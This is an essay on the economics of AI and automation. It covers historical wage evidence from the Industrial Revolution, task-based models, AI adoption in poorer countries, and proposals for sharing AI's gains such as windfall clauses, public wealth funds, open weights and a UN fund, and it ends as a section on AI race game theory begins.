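In the early 1700s, hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. By about 1795, power-assisted machines had cut this to 300 hours, as Acemoglu and Johnson recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Anyone who bought cotton cloth gained from the cheaper yarn. The remaining spinners produced far more per hour, so mill owners could afford to pay them more, though nothing forced them to. Many hand spinners lost their work. But the extra yarn increased demand for weavers, and from about 1780 to 1800 handloom weaving paid so well that thousands took it up, including many former spinners. Later, factories and railways created jobs that had hardly existed before, such as machinist and conductor.

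It also mattered who owned the machines. The spinning jenny was small enough for a cottage, but the water-frame needed a factory. Cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1780, that the poor had the jennies and the rich had most of the patented machines. When a machine does the work, its owner collects the income, and can earn a lot if others can't easily get a similar machine. Inventing a machine did not guarantee wealth. Samuel Crompton, whose spinning mule transformed the industry, died poor, while Richard Arkwright became very rich.

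In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) combine most of these effects in one model. To make and sell a shirt, a company must design it, spin the yarn, weave and dye the fabric, keep accounts and find customers. Each task goes either to people or to capital, which includes machines and software. In the simplest version, every task accounts for the same fixed share of total income, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do.

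Acemoglu and Restrepo place the tasks on a line of length one, running from N − 1 to N. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest, so labour's share is N − I. Automation raises I and lowers the share. New tasks that people do better than machines raise N, and the share rises again. Total wages are then simple to calculate:

total wages = output × labour's share

Suppose output is 100 and people do 60 per cent of the tasks, so wages total 60. Machines then take over a sixth of the people's tasks, and labour's share of output falls to 50 per cent. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows, but it must grow by more than 20 per cent, to above 120, before total wages exceed 60 and workers as a group gain anything.

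| | Output | Labour's share | Total wages | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Output grows 10% | 110 | 50% | 55 | 55 |
| Output grows 20% | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Output grows 40% | 140 | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| Output grows 20% and new tasks restore the share | 120 | 60% | 72 | 48 |

Output can grow while workers become poorer. If it rises from 100 to 110 and workers' income falls by 5, the owners gain 15. Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly better than the cheap labour it replaces, because it takes over their tasks but adds little to output. New tasks help workers most. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. They also estimate that in the three decades before 2019, automation displaced American workers faster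 than it had before, while new tasks appeared more slowly.

The model treats workers as a group, so total wages can rise while one trade collapses. It also assumes that workers and owners are different people. A clerk whose pension fund holds shares in the companies that own the machines recovers some of her lost wages, but most of the world's workers own few shares or none.

### British wages from 1780 to 1840

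*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, much as in the worked example. If output per worker starts at 100, the model predicts that wages would rise from 60 to 73 (half of 146), or by about 22 per cent. For wages to rise by only 12 per cent, labour's share would have to fall to 46 per cent.

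The pause in wage growth ended around the time Friedrich Engels made it famous in his 1845 book on the English working class. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent, and by 1900 labour's share of income was back to its old level. But the real wage had not grown at all between 1800 and 1830, so many people saw no gain during their whole working lives.

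Allen thinks the decades-long pause in wage growth was part of how the economy grew. New machines raised the yearly return on capital from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent, and owners reinvested their profits. Once they had built up enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages rose along with output. On this account, no one had to intervene to end the pause.

Acemoglu and Johnson are less confident that such a recovery is automatic. They describe the handloom weavers, who had prospered from mechanical spinning. Power looms spread in the 1810s and mechanized weaving too, and the weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

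Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages recovered because railways and new industries created new tasks, which became widespread only after about 1850, and because workers gained the power to demand a share. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the government stopped workers from bargaining together. Allen's explanation implies that patience and investment may be enough, while Acemoglu and Johnson's implies that the result depends on which machines people choose to build and who has political power. It is hard to tell from British history which explanation is right, because capital, new kinds of work and the number of voters all grew in the later nineteenth century.

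Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures behind both accounts. By his calculation, Allen's own method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 per cent, not 46. He also argues that Allen calculated labour's share with the wrong real wage, one adjusted for the prices of what workers bought. That wage measures living standards, but labour's share depends on the prices of what workers produced. The two sets of prices diverged because British manufactures, especially cotton textiles, were becoming much cheaper. Using output prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. Profits did take a growing part of national income, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

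Other historians are more optimistic about wages. Crafts cites estimates that real earnings grew by 35 or 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Neither he nor Allen finds the higher estimate convincing, and Crafts uses Allen's figures for earnings. He thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew by an average of less than 0.4 per cent a year in the six decades after 1770. The population was also growing so fast that, judging by earlier experience, wages should have fallen.

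Crafts's correction changes the account of who received the gains more than the account of how workers lived. Even on his figures, real wages rose more slowly than output per worker until about 1830. But some of the gains that workers missed went abroad. A given quantity of British exports bought little more than half as many imports in 1840 as in 1801, which suggests that foreign customers received much of the benefit of cheap British cloth. The cotton mills may therefore have spread prosperity more widely than Engels thought, but this did little to help weavers in Manchester, since no side in the dispute denies that weavers' wages collapsed.

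More recent automation has also hurt some workers. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson help direct, reports that automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected.

### Phones on the Kerala coast

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's most encouraging example, the mobile phone, rests partly on a study of fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala. Before they had phones, the fishermen landed their sardines without knowing the price at other beaches, and between 5 and 8 per cent of the catch went to waste on average. According to the *Economist*'s account of the study, quoted in the blog post *How the Mobile Phone brought down the price of Fish* (2007), eleven fishermen at Badagara beach threw away their catches on 14 January 1997, although 27 buyers within 15 kilometres would have taken the fish.

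Phone companies extended their networks along the coast in stages between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, could see what changed as each area got coverage. Fishermen began calling ahead from their boats and sailing to wherever the price was best. Prices along the coast converged, and fish no longer went to waste. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 per cent on average and consumer prices fell by 4 per cent, according to an *Economist* article reproduced in NextBillion's *Economics Focus*. A phone typically paid for itself within two months.

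Both sides gained without any redistribution. The phone did not replace fishermen, and they could buy one themselves, as cottage spinners could buy a spinning jenny. There was also a large, simple inefficiency to remove. Where any of these conditions is missing, a similar tool may do less. For example, mobile coverage reduced differences in grain prices between markets in Niger, but a text-message service for Indian farmers did not raise the prices they received.

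A critique on ICTworks, a site about technology in development, also questions the Kerala results. It argues that higher fishing costs could have pushed up prices without raising profits. That doesn't explain why fish stopped going to waste. The critique also argues that Jensen generalised from a handful of ports to the whole developing world. This objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to predictions about AI based on sardine markets.

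### Arriving early and being used a lot

A technology can reach a poor country quickly and still do little for it if people there use little of it. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri therefore measure arrival and use separately. The adoption lag is the number of years until a technology arrives in a country, and the intensity gap is how much less of it the country uses per person than rich countries do. For example, two countries may both have had electricity since 1900, but if one generates a tenth as much per person, it may have enough for lamps but not for factories. Schellekens (2025) applies both measures to AI in *The Next Great Divergence*.

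Comin and Mestieri found that over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached poor countries with ever shorter delays, but those countries have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. The long early delays help explain why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and the gap in intensity explains much of the divergence in the twentieth. The date a country first gets a technology, whether tractors, telephones or chatbots, is therefore a poor guide to its future income.

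AI has spread faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. The adoption lag has almost disappeared because a company can release a chatbot in most countries on the same day. By late 2025, AI had gained 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 per cent of them lived in developing countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the United Nations Development Programme. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

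The 70 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because more than four-fifths of the world's people live in developing countries. Two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with only about one in twenty in many of the poorest. UNDP also reports that women in South Asia are up to 40 per cent less likely than men to own a smartphone. According to Schellekens, fewer than one in five rural residents in Asia and the Pacific can use the basic functions of a spreadsheet, so many people who get access to AI may not be able to do much paid work with it.

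Optimists can also point to falling prices. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold in two years. Many chatbots are free for light use. But the 280-fold drop is for a fixed level of ability. The best models improve as old ones get cheaper, and companies limit free use of them. A user in Malawi may therefore have a better chatbot every year and still be as far behind a bank in New York as before.

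Even heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee a benefit, so counts of users can overstate how many people gain from it. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first from a body that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, and those who used a version designed to give hints did 127 per cent better. When the researchers later tested everyone without help, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one.

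The panel found that AI did the most good where the things it depended on were already in place. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and has saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. This was possible because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. As in Kerala, cheap technology reached people who needed it, but in a country without such clinics, the screening would identify people who were going blind without getting them treated.

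### Who owns what AI needs

Pessimists point first to who owns the technology. According to the United Nations panel, 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, 15 per cent was in China, and 10 per cent was elsewhere. Epoch AI's published estimates for all AI compute are roughly similar. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of these 107 models.

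Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Each has at least 80 per cent of its market. Three companies together hold more than 60 per cent of the cloud computing market, and three hold more than 60 per cent of the market for access to AI models.

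Market shares measure the power to charge high prices, not profit. A model developer that raises its prices may lose customers to an open-weight rival only three months behind. A chip designer runs less of this risk, because Chinese chips are weaker and a new factory takes years to build. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia made a profit of about $73 billion on sales of $130 billion. In the task model's terms, the scarce input so far has been chips more than ideas, and much of the money that businesses pay for AI goes to the owners of chip companies. The panel warns that even companies with no AI business pay these rents.

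Concentrated ownership can exist alongside widespread benefits, as it did when Arkwright became rich while cloth became cheap. A billion users and a 75 per cent American share of compute are consistent with a world in which nearly everyone gains something and a few people gain enormously. Such a world is compatible with the Central Claim, but people who want gaps to narrow, or who don't want to depend on someone else's goodwill, have reason to object to it.

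### Jobs and wages so far

The United Nations panel reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to that of other workers. In Denmark, researchers found that AI had almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

The panel takes the contrast as evidence that one technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, since Danish employers and unions bargain over much of what American employers decide alone. But the two results come from different data and methods, and the American figure covers only the youngest workers. Some of the American decline may also have other causes, such as higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic. The comparison would be stronger if researchers followed the same age groups in both countries in the same way.

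If the American figure does reflect AI, young workers may be losing the routine tasks that used to teach them their trade, while experienced colleagues use AI to do more. Schellekens notes that older, more skilled workers may benefit. But AI may also narrow gaps between people who do the same work, because it often helps weaker performers most. The jobs most exposed to AI are also unusually well paid, unlike those that factory robots replaced. AI could therefore reduce inequality among employees while widening the gap between employees and owners, and wage statistics alone would not show that wider gap.

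Companies' statements about AI are a poor guide to its economic effects. The panel warns of "AI washing", in which businesses exaggerate what their AI can do, and says this is a particular problem when they blame layoffs on AI. It also notes that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. New tasks on that scale would restore labour's share of income, but they took nearly eighty years to appear.

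Cautious economists expect AI to raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 1 per cent over ten years, while others expect total output to be 5 to 7 per cent higher. In the task model, these forecasts leave little room for automation to reduce labour's share of income without reducing total wages. If the share starts at 60 per cent and AI raises output by 1 per cent, total wages fall unless the share stays above 59.4 per cent. If output rises by 7 per cent, the share can fall to about 56 per cent before total wages decline.

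At the other extreme, the panel describes a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold. Labour's share falls towards zero once machines do more than about 80 per cent of tasks, and real wages drop sharply. Total wages would still grow if labour kept even 7 per cent of the larger output, so the scenario is bad for workers only because they keep almost nothing. Their standard of living would then depend on what they own or what governments give them.

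A new technology may still have large effects even if they have been slow to appear. Companies often have to retrain staff, organise their data and change how they work before the technology makes them more productive. In the meantime, productivity may hardly rise or may even fall. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

### Whether poor countries are falling behind

UNDP's report takes its title from the Great Divergence of the nineteenth century. In 1800, according to an accompanying UNDP essay, life expectancy in most countries was below 40 and there was "almost no income gap" between regions. By 1900, the industrial powers were far richer and their people lived much longer. UNDP fears that AI could have a similar effect, because rich countries have the skills, power supplies and institutions to use it well, and the money to retrain people who lose their jobs. Schellekens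 mentions Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where AI could displace workers before their governments can afford to help them.

This forecast about incomes rests mainly on evidence about preparedness. UNDP's examples show that countries without frontier developers can already benefit from AI. In Mongolia, lenders have used AI credit scoring to make more than $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses, and flood forecasts in north-east India have become twice as accurate. But these are single projects, and no data yet show that AI has widened or narrowed the income gap between rich and poor countries.

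The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made a bleaker forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. Many poor countries have grown by exporting raw materials or goods made with cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz argued that AI would save both labour and resources, so rich countries would need less of what poor ones sell. A few dominant companies, mostly in rich countries, would also collect profits from around the world. The two economists feared that poor countries could lose much of what they had gained from half a century of trade.

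They were mostly right about who would benefit. The main exception is China, which grew rich enough to compete through the kind of export manufacturing they thought AI would undermine. Chinese developers also give away the weights of many of their best models, which makes it harder for American companies to charge the whole world for access.

AI has so far increased demand for resources. Data centres need copper, other minerals and a great deal of power, and the International Energy Agency expects their electricity use to more than double between 2024 and 2030. Countries that export the minerals may earn more, although the United Nations panel warns that the environmental damage falls disproportionately on the global South.

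The prediction about labour is the most important and the hardest to check. Research by the International Monetary Fund suggests that jobs in poorer countries are less exposed to AI because fewer people there work in offices. Workers there are safer from replacement for now, but they also have less to gain from AI at work. The risk is greatest for the office jobs that poorer countries do have, such as those in Philippine call centres, which, like garment factories, sell cheap labour to foreign companies. Most studies of AI and work cover rich countries, large companies and formal jobs, so economists could easily miss the early losses in a place like Manila.

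## Ways to share the gains from AI

Dennis and colleagues sort benefit sharing into financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources for building them. Suppose a call centre in Manila closes because its American client has switched to AI. Sharing proceeds would mean sending the former staff some of the money the AI earns. Sharing access would mean giving them cheap use of the AI so that they can sell a different service. Sharing resources would mean helping the Philippines get chips, data and trained engineers so that more of the AI industry is based there.

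Money is the most flexible of these, because people can spend it on rent as easily as on software. But a country that receives only money still relies on foreign AI and on whoever sends the money.

### A promise made before the profits arrive

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The rate rises in steps, as with income tax, as a company's profits grow relative to world output. Here is the paper's illustrative schedule, applied to a firm whose profits equal 2 per cent of world output.

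| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in this bracket | The firm's profits in this bracket | The firm gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 2% | 0.209% |

The firm gives away 0.209 per cent of world output, or about 10.5 per cent of its profits. If world output is $100 trillion, a round figure somewhat below today's, the firm makes $2 trillion in profit and gives away $209 billion a year, about $25 for each person alive.

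In the schedule's lower brackets, firms would give very little. With the same world output, a firm earning $1 trillion would give $9 billion, less than 1 per cent of its profits. Nvidia would have given nothing from its profit of about $73 billion in the year to January 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the schedule this way to keep signatories competitive with companies that had not signed. They also wanted signatories always to have a reason to earn more, so even in the top bracket a firm would keep half of each extra dollar.

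A company might sign because the promise costs little while the windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, but discounting their figures at their assumed rate of 10 per cent a year gives closer to $1 billion. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year.

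The same reasoning supports their legal case. American courts give managers wide freedom to make gifts that may benefit the company, and judge a decision by what managers knew when they made it. In 2005, Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay at a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but nobody could have known in 2005 what the options would be worth.

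Promising to share a windfall costs a company little while the windfall is unlikely, but as it becomes more likely, the expected cost rises and the company has more reason to escape the promise. OpenAI began as a pure non-profit and adopted a similar arrangement in 2019, under which investors' returns above a cap would go to the non-profit. Dennis and colleagues recount that by early 2025 it was planning to abandon the arrangement to attract investors. The non-profit now holds shares in the company instead. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against shareholders' interests but does not oblige them to give away profits above any level.

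A contract that outsiders could enforce would be harder to drop, but a firm might still move its profits to a related company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues thought careful drafting could prevent some of this but could not stop a firm determined to break its word. They also did not settle who would distribute the money. They wanted distributors to be effective, accountable and legitimate, but also acceptable to the developers. That last condition gives the donors some influence over money that should belong to other people.

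Elected governments could instead tax the profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this might be better overall. But campaigners for their clause need to persuade only a company, not a political majority, and the money can cross borders. A tax on an American company goes to the American treasury, and rich countries have a poor record of passing money on to poorer ones. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid.

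### How much a government could raise

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI must become for the income it generates to fund a large government transfer. His test case is $12,000 a year for every American adult, about 11 per cent of national output. He uses a task model like Acemoglu and Restrepo's, but keeps the division of tasks between machines and people fixed and assumes that no new kinds of work appear.

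Let γ be the productivity of AI on the tasks machines can do, where 1 is the level of automation before AI. The government can afford the transfer once γ reaches

γ* = [ (B/Y) ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × R) ]^σ, where R = a^(1/σ) × (A × κ)^(1 − 1/σ)

B/Y is the transfer as a share of output. Θ is the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, and c is the share spent on running costs and compliance. R is machines' share of national income when γ is 1. It depends on the share of tasks machines can do (a), general productivity (A) and the capital stock relative to annual output (κ). σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one kind of task for another.

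For the United States, Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5 per cent, the effective rate of federal corporate tax. He sets c at 60 per cent, a at 42 per cent and σ at 0.66. With his other figures, R is about 14 per cent. After costs of 60 per cent, the government collects 14.5 per cent of the machines' remaining income. That is 5.8 per cent of their total income, or about 0.8 per cent of national output. The government needs 11 per cent of output, 13.5 times as much. Because the machines' income grows faster than their productivity in the model, γ has to rise only to 13.5^0.66, or about 5.6. If the public captured a third of AI income after costs, the threshold would fall to 3.2.

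The figure of 5.6 has a serious problem, because the formula doesn't cap the machines' share of national output at 100 per cent. A government that collects 5.8 per cent of the machines' income can never raise more than 5.8 per cent of national output, even if machines earn everything. To raise 11 per cent, it would need machines to earn 190 per cent of national output, which is impossible. With one-third capture the arithmetic works, but machines would have to take 83 per cent of all income.

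On Nayebi's estimate of costs, no AI could fund the transfer unless the public captured at least 27.5 per cent of the income. This makes his main conclusion, that institutions matter as well as capability, stronger than he stated it. A transfer of 5 per cent of output would be feasible at the current American rate, with a threshold of 3.3, though AI income would still have to make up 86 per cent of national income.

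Nayebi also finds that the transfer is easier to fund when a few companies dominate the market, because they earn larger profits that a government can tax. He does not recommend monopoly, though. If regulators force prices down, customers get the gain directly, and the government has to raise the revenue elsewhere.

Nayebi states that the equations do not determine whether anyone should share the gains, how much they should share or with whom. A calculation that uses American figures also doesn't show that only Americans have a claim, since workers, users, suppliers and the people whose writing went into the training data live in many countries. He uses American tax revenue to show what the United States can afford, and treats who should receive the money as a separate question.

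### Public wealth funds

Governments can also own some of the assets that produce the income. A public wealth fund receives money or shares, invests them, and passes some of the returns to the public budget or directly to citizens. Norway pays its oil revenue into such a fund. Singapore's government can spend up to half of the long-run returns it expects from its invested reserves. Abu Dhabi has several large state investors, so the public has a claim on profits there beyond the 9 per cent federal corporate tax.

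These funds grew out of oil and national savings. Licence fees, royalties on scarce compute, or public shares in data centres could fund an AI version, but Nayebi describes these as options for governments, and his existing examples all come from outside AI. Such a fund can fail if politicians raid it or use it to reward their friends. A government that depends on dividends from AI companies may also be reluctant to regulate them.

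A national fund benefits the country that owns it, so a Norwegian fund would not help people in Malawi. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international version, the AI growth bond, in which a group of governments buys shares along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends across borders. The shares would tend to rise in value when AI was disrupting the most jobs, so the scheme would work partly as insurance. But someone has to buy the shares first, which is hardest for the countries that most need the insurance.

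### Cheaper access and open weights

In early 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere. In the poorest group of countries, a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average person's yearly income. A developer could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, and recover the money from richer customers. But people in rich countries can disguise their location to get the lower price, and a company that is losing money can't easily afford discounts. Dennis and colleagues found no leading developer that had tried charging less in poorer countries.

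Governments can subsidise access to AI, as donors subsidise vaccines, but tend to favour their own companies' products. The sums have also been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved less than $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI.

The supplier can end access under any of these methods. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

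Open weights avoid this problem, and they are the largest transfer of AI now under way. The developer pays for training. A hospital in Nairobi can run the model on its own machines, keep its patients' records in the building, and train the model further on local cases. It pays for chips and electricity but no licence fee. People who never download a model can also benefit, because many companies can offer the same model online and compete on price.

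António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, pointed to these advantages in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Adapting an existing model saves local developers most of the time and money they would need to build one. India has made home-grown applications of open models a core part of its national AI programme. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. Download totals, such as the Chinese count of 10 billion, overstate the number of users because one developer may download many files.

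Giving models away has limits as a way to share the gains. The largest models need more hardware than most universities in poor countries own. The developer alone decides whether to publish the next version, and usually publishes for commercial reasons, such as attracting users or undercutting a rival. If those reasons disappear, the developer may stop publishing, and the copies people already have will soon fall behind newer models.

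The other objection is misuse. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close an abuser's account, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Dennis and colleagues mention cyberattacks, intrusive surveillance and help with biological weapons, and point out that poorer countries have fewer resources to deal with these harms. They think the damage could be large enough to outweigh all the international benefits.

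Keeping one company's model closed gives only limited protection against misuse. The best open models trail the best public ones by only a few months, so a capability that one developer withholds may soon be free to download from another. That delay can still give programmers time to repair vulnerable software, but it helps much less against a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare. Publishing weights is therefore easy to justify when a model gives criminals little they could not find elsewhere, but hard to justify for the first model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

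Open weights can also create dependence. The best open models are Chinese, and American companies, including large ones, build on them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. A company that has built its products around one model may take a long time to replace it.

The companies could afford the American alternatives, so their choices are good evidence that open weights are valuable. A company with its own copy of a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, whereas a customer renting a closed American model could lose access if Washington restricted it. But the company still depends on Chinese developers for improvements, and it can't easily tell whether training left hidden flaws. More American open models would give companies an alternative and the rest of the world another source of free models.

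### Chips, skills and a global fund

Countries that want to build or adapt AI need compute. Governments can buy chips together and divide the computing time by agreed rules, much as the members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, share its machines. Donors can also pay for time on commercial cloud services. This requires no construction and can grow with demand, but the donor can stop paying at any time.

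Participants at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to provide regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The countries best able to help have reasons to hold back, because they regard advanced chips as strategic goods and the United States restricts their export.

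Chips are of little benefit to a country without people who can use them. Global Issues' *Guterres* reported that more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-backed training network. But a training programme may mostly benefit employers abroad unless there are good jobs at home. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there.

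Local data matters too, because most leading models work best in English. The Canadian company Cohere has collected text in dozens of neglected languages through its Aya project and made it public. A data trust could also license data to developers and take a percentage of what they earn. Some of that money could go to people whose work makes AI possible, and Seger and colleagues give that work as a reason for sharing profits.

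Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for these things in the countries with the least AI capacity. His 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that build leading models (tier 4). He estimated that with $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. A tier 1 country typically has a national strategy, basic computing in a university or ministry, and a few trials in fields such as health or farming.

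Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money voluntarily. Technology platforms might contribute between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess its investments. Guterres suggested releasing money as countries reach agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

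Payment by results discourages waste, but it may penalise the weakest governments, which find milestones hardest to reach. The larger danger is that the promised money never arrives. Guterres found that several recent announcements of AI funding identified no clear source. Many also covered only one region. Even if a proposed $60 billion fund for Africa reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere could still get nothing.

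At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He told delegates that this was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's yearly revenue. He presented the fund again in Geneva in July, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the initiatives his successor will inherit. The fund was still a proposal in late November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

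### Whether benefits can come with conditions

A government might send chips to a poorer country because it thinks people there have a claim to AI's benefits. It might want customers, since a health ministry that has built its records around American software will probably keep buying it. Or it might want something in return, such as a promise to follow safety rules. Dennis and colleagues find all three motives in current policy, often mixed together. When the United States pledged $100 million to widen access to AI in developing countries, it could expect both goodwill and future sales.

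The motive for sharing AI matters most when circumstances change. A company that offers discounts to win a market can raise its prices once it has won. A state that shares AI to gain allies may stop when it no longer needs them, and a country that had planned around the help could be worse off than if it had never received it. A company or state that shares because others have a claim to the gains still has a reason to continue.

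AI accidents and attacks can cross borders, so every country gains if all of them follow safety rules, but each may prefer to be the exception. Sharing certain benefits only with countries that follow the rules gives more of them a reason to comply, and nuclear treaties have used the same incentive. Sometimes no condition is necessary because sharing protects the giver too. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions to prevent collisions, and it could likewise share AI that defends computer networks.

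Attaching conditions to shared benefits is hard to reconcile with the Central Claim that everyone is entitled to benefit. A man who owes his neighbour $100 can't withhold the money until she votes for his candidate. Likewise, if people have a claim to benefit from AI, a rich state has no right to withhold the benefit until their government supports that state at the United Nations.

Some conditions are compatible with people's claim to benefit from AI. Requiring that money for clinics be spent on clinics helps the people with the claim get what is theirs. Requiring recipients to keep dangerous model weights secure protects everyone else, and an entitlement to benefit from a technology doesn't include a right to endanger other people with it. Conditions that mainly benefit the giver, such as a duty to use only its cloud services or a ban on building competing models, conflict with the claim.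 Under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, many transfers of green technology came with restrictive intellectual-property terms, which made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs.

The case is harder when a government rejects reasonable safety rules and its citizens lose the benefits of AI. The claim to those benefits belongs to the citizens, many of whom had no say in the decision. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that other considerations can outweigh this claim, and a serious danger to other countries might. Such a danger would justify withholding large amounts of compute or the weights of a dangerous model, but not cash payments to poor families or a tool that reads chest X-rays, since neither threatens anyone.

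The conditions that are easiest to defend apply only to the things that create the danger, and people keep a basic level of benefit whatever their government does. Rich states would then have less to bargain with. Someone must also decide what counts as safe, and a state that wants to prevent competition could call its ban on rival models a safety rule. One test is whether it would accept the same rule for its own companies.

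Buyers can also set conditions. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said countries should buy an AI model only if they can cut it off in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. France can make such a demand with the leverage of the whole European market. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer that disliked its terms could stop selling there, so Mottley would have a better chance if her neighbours insisted on the same terms.

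## Why competitors race when all would gain from restraint

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Both companies have since released stronger models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with the two executives' exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

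Each company might gain from racing even if its rivals stopped, in which case assurances that they will stop would not slow it down. Or each might be willing to stop if it could be sure the others would too, and then such assurances might be enough. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish these situations.

### One race, two kinds of game

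Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a race simple enough to work out by hand. Two companies develop a technology over nine rounds on average. In each round, they simultaneously choose whether to be careful or cut corners. A careful company advances one step and earns 1 point, or 0.6 if its rival cuts corners. A company that cuts corners advances one and a half steps and earns 2.4 points against a careful rival, or 2 against one that also cuts corners. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. But a company that wins or ties after cutting corners in every round has a probability p of losing everything.

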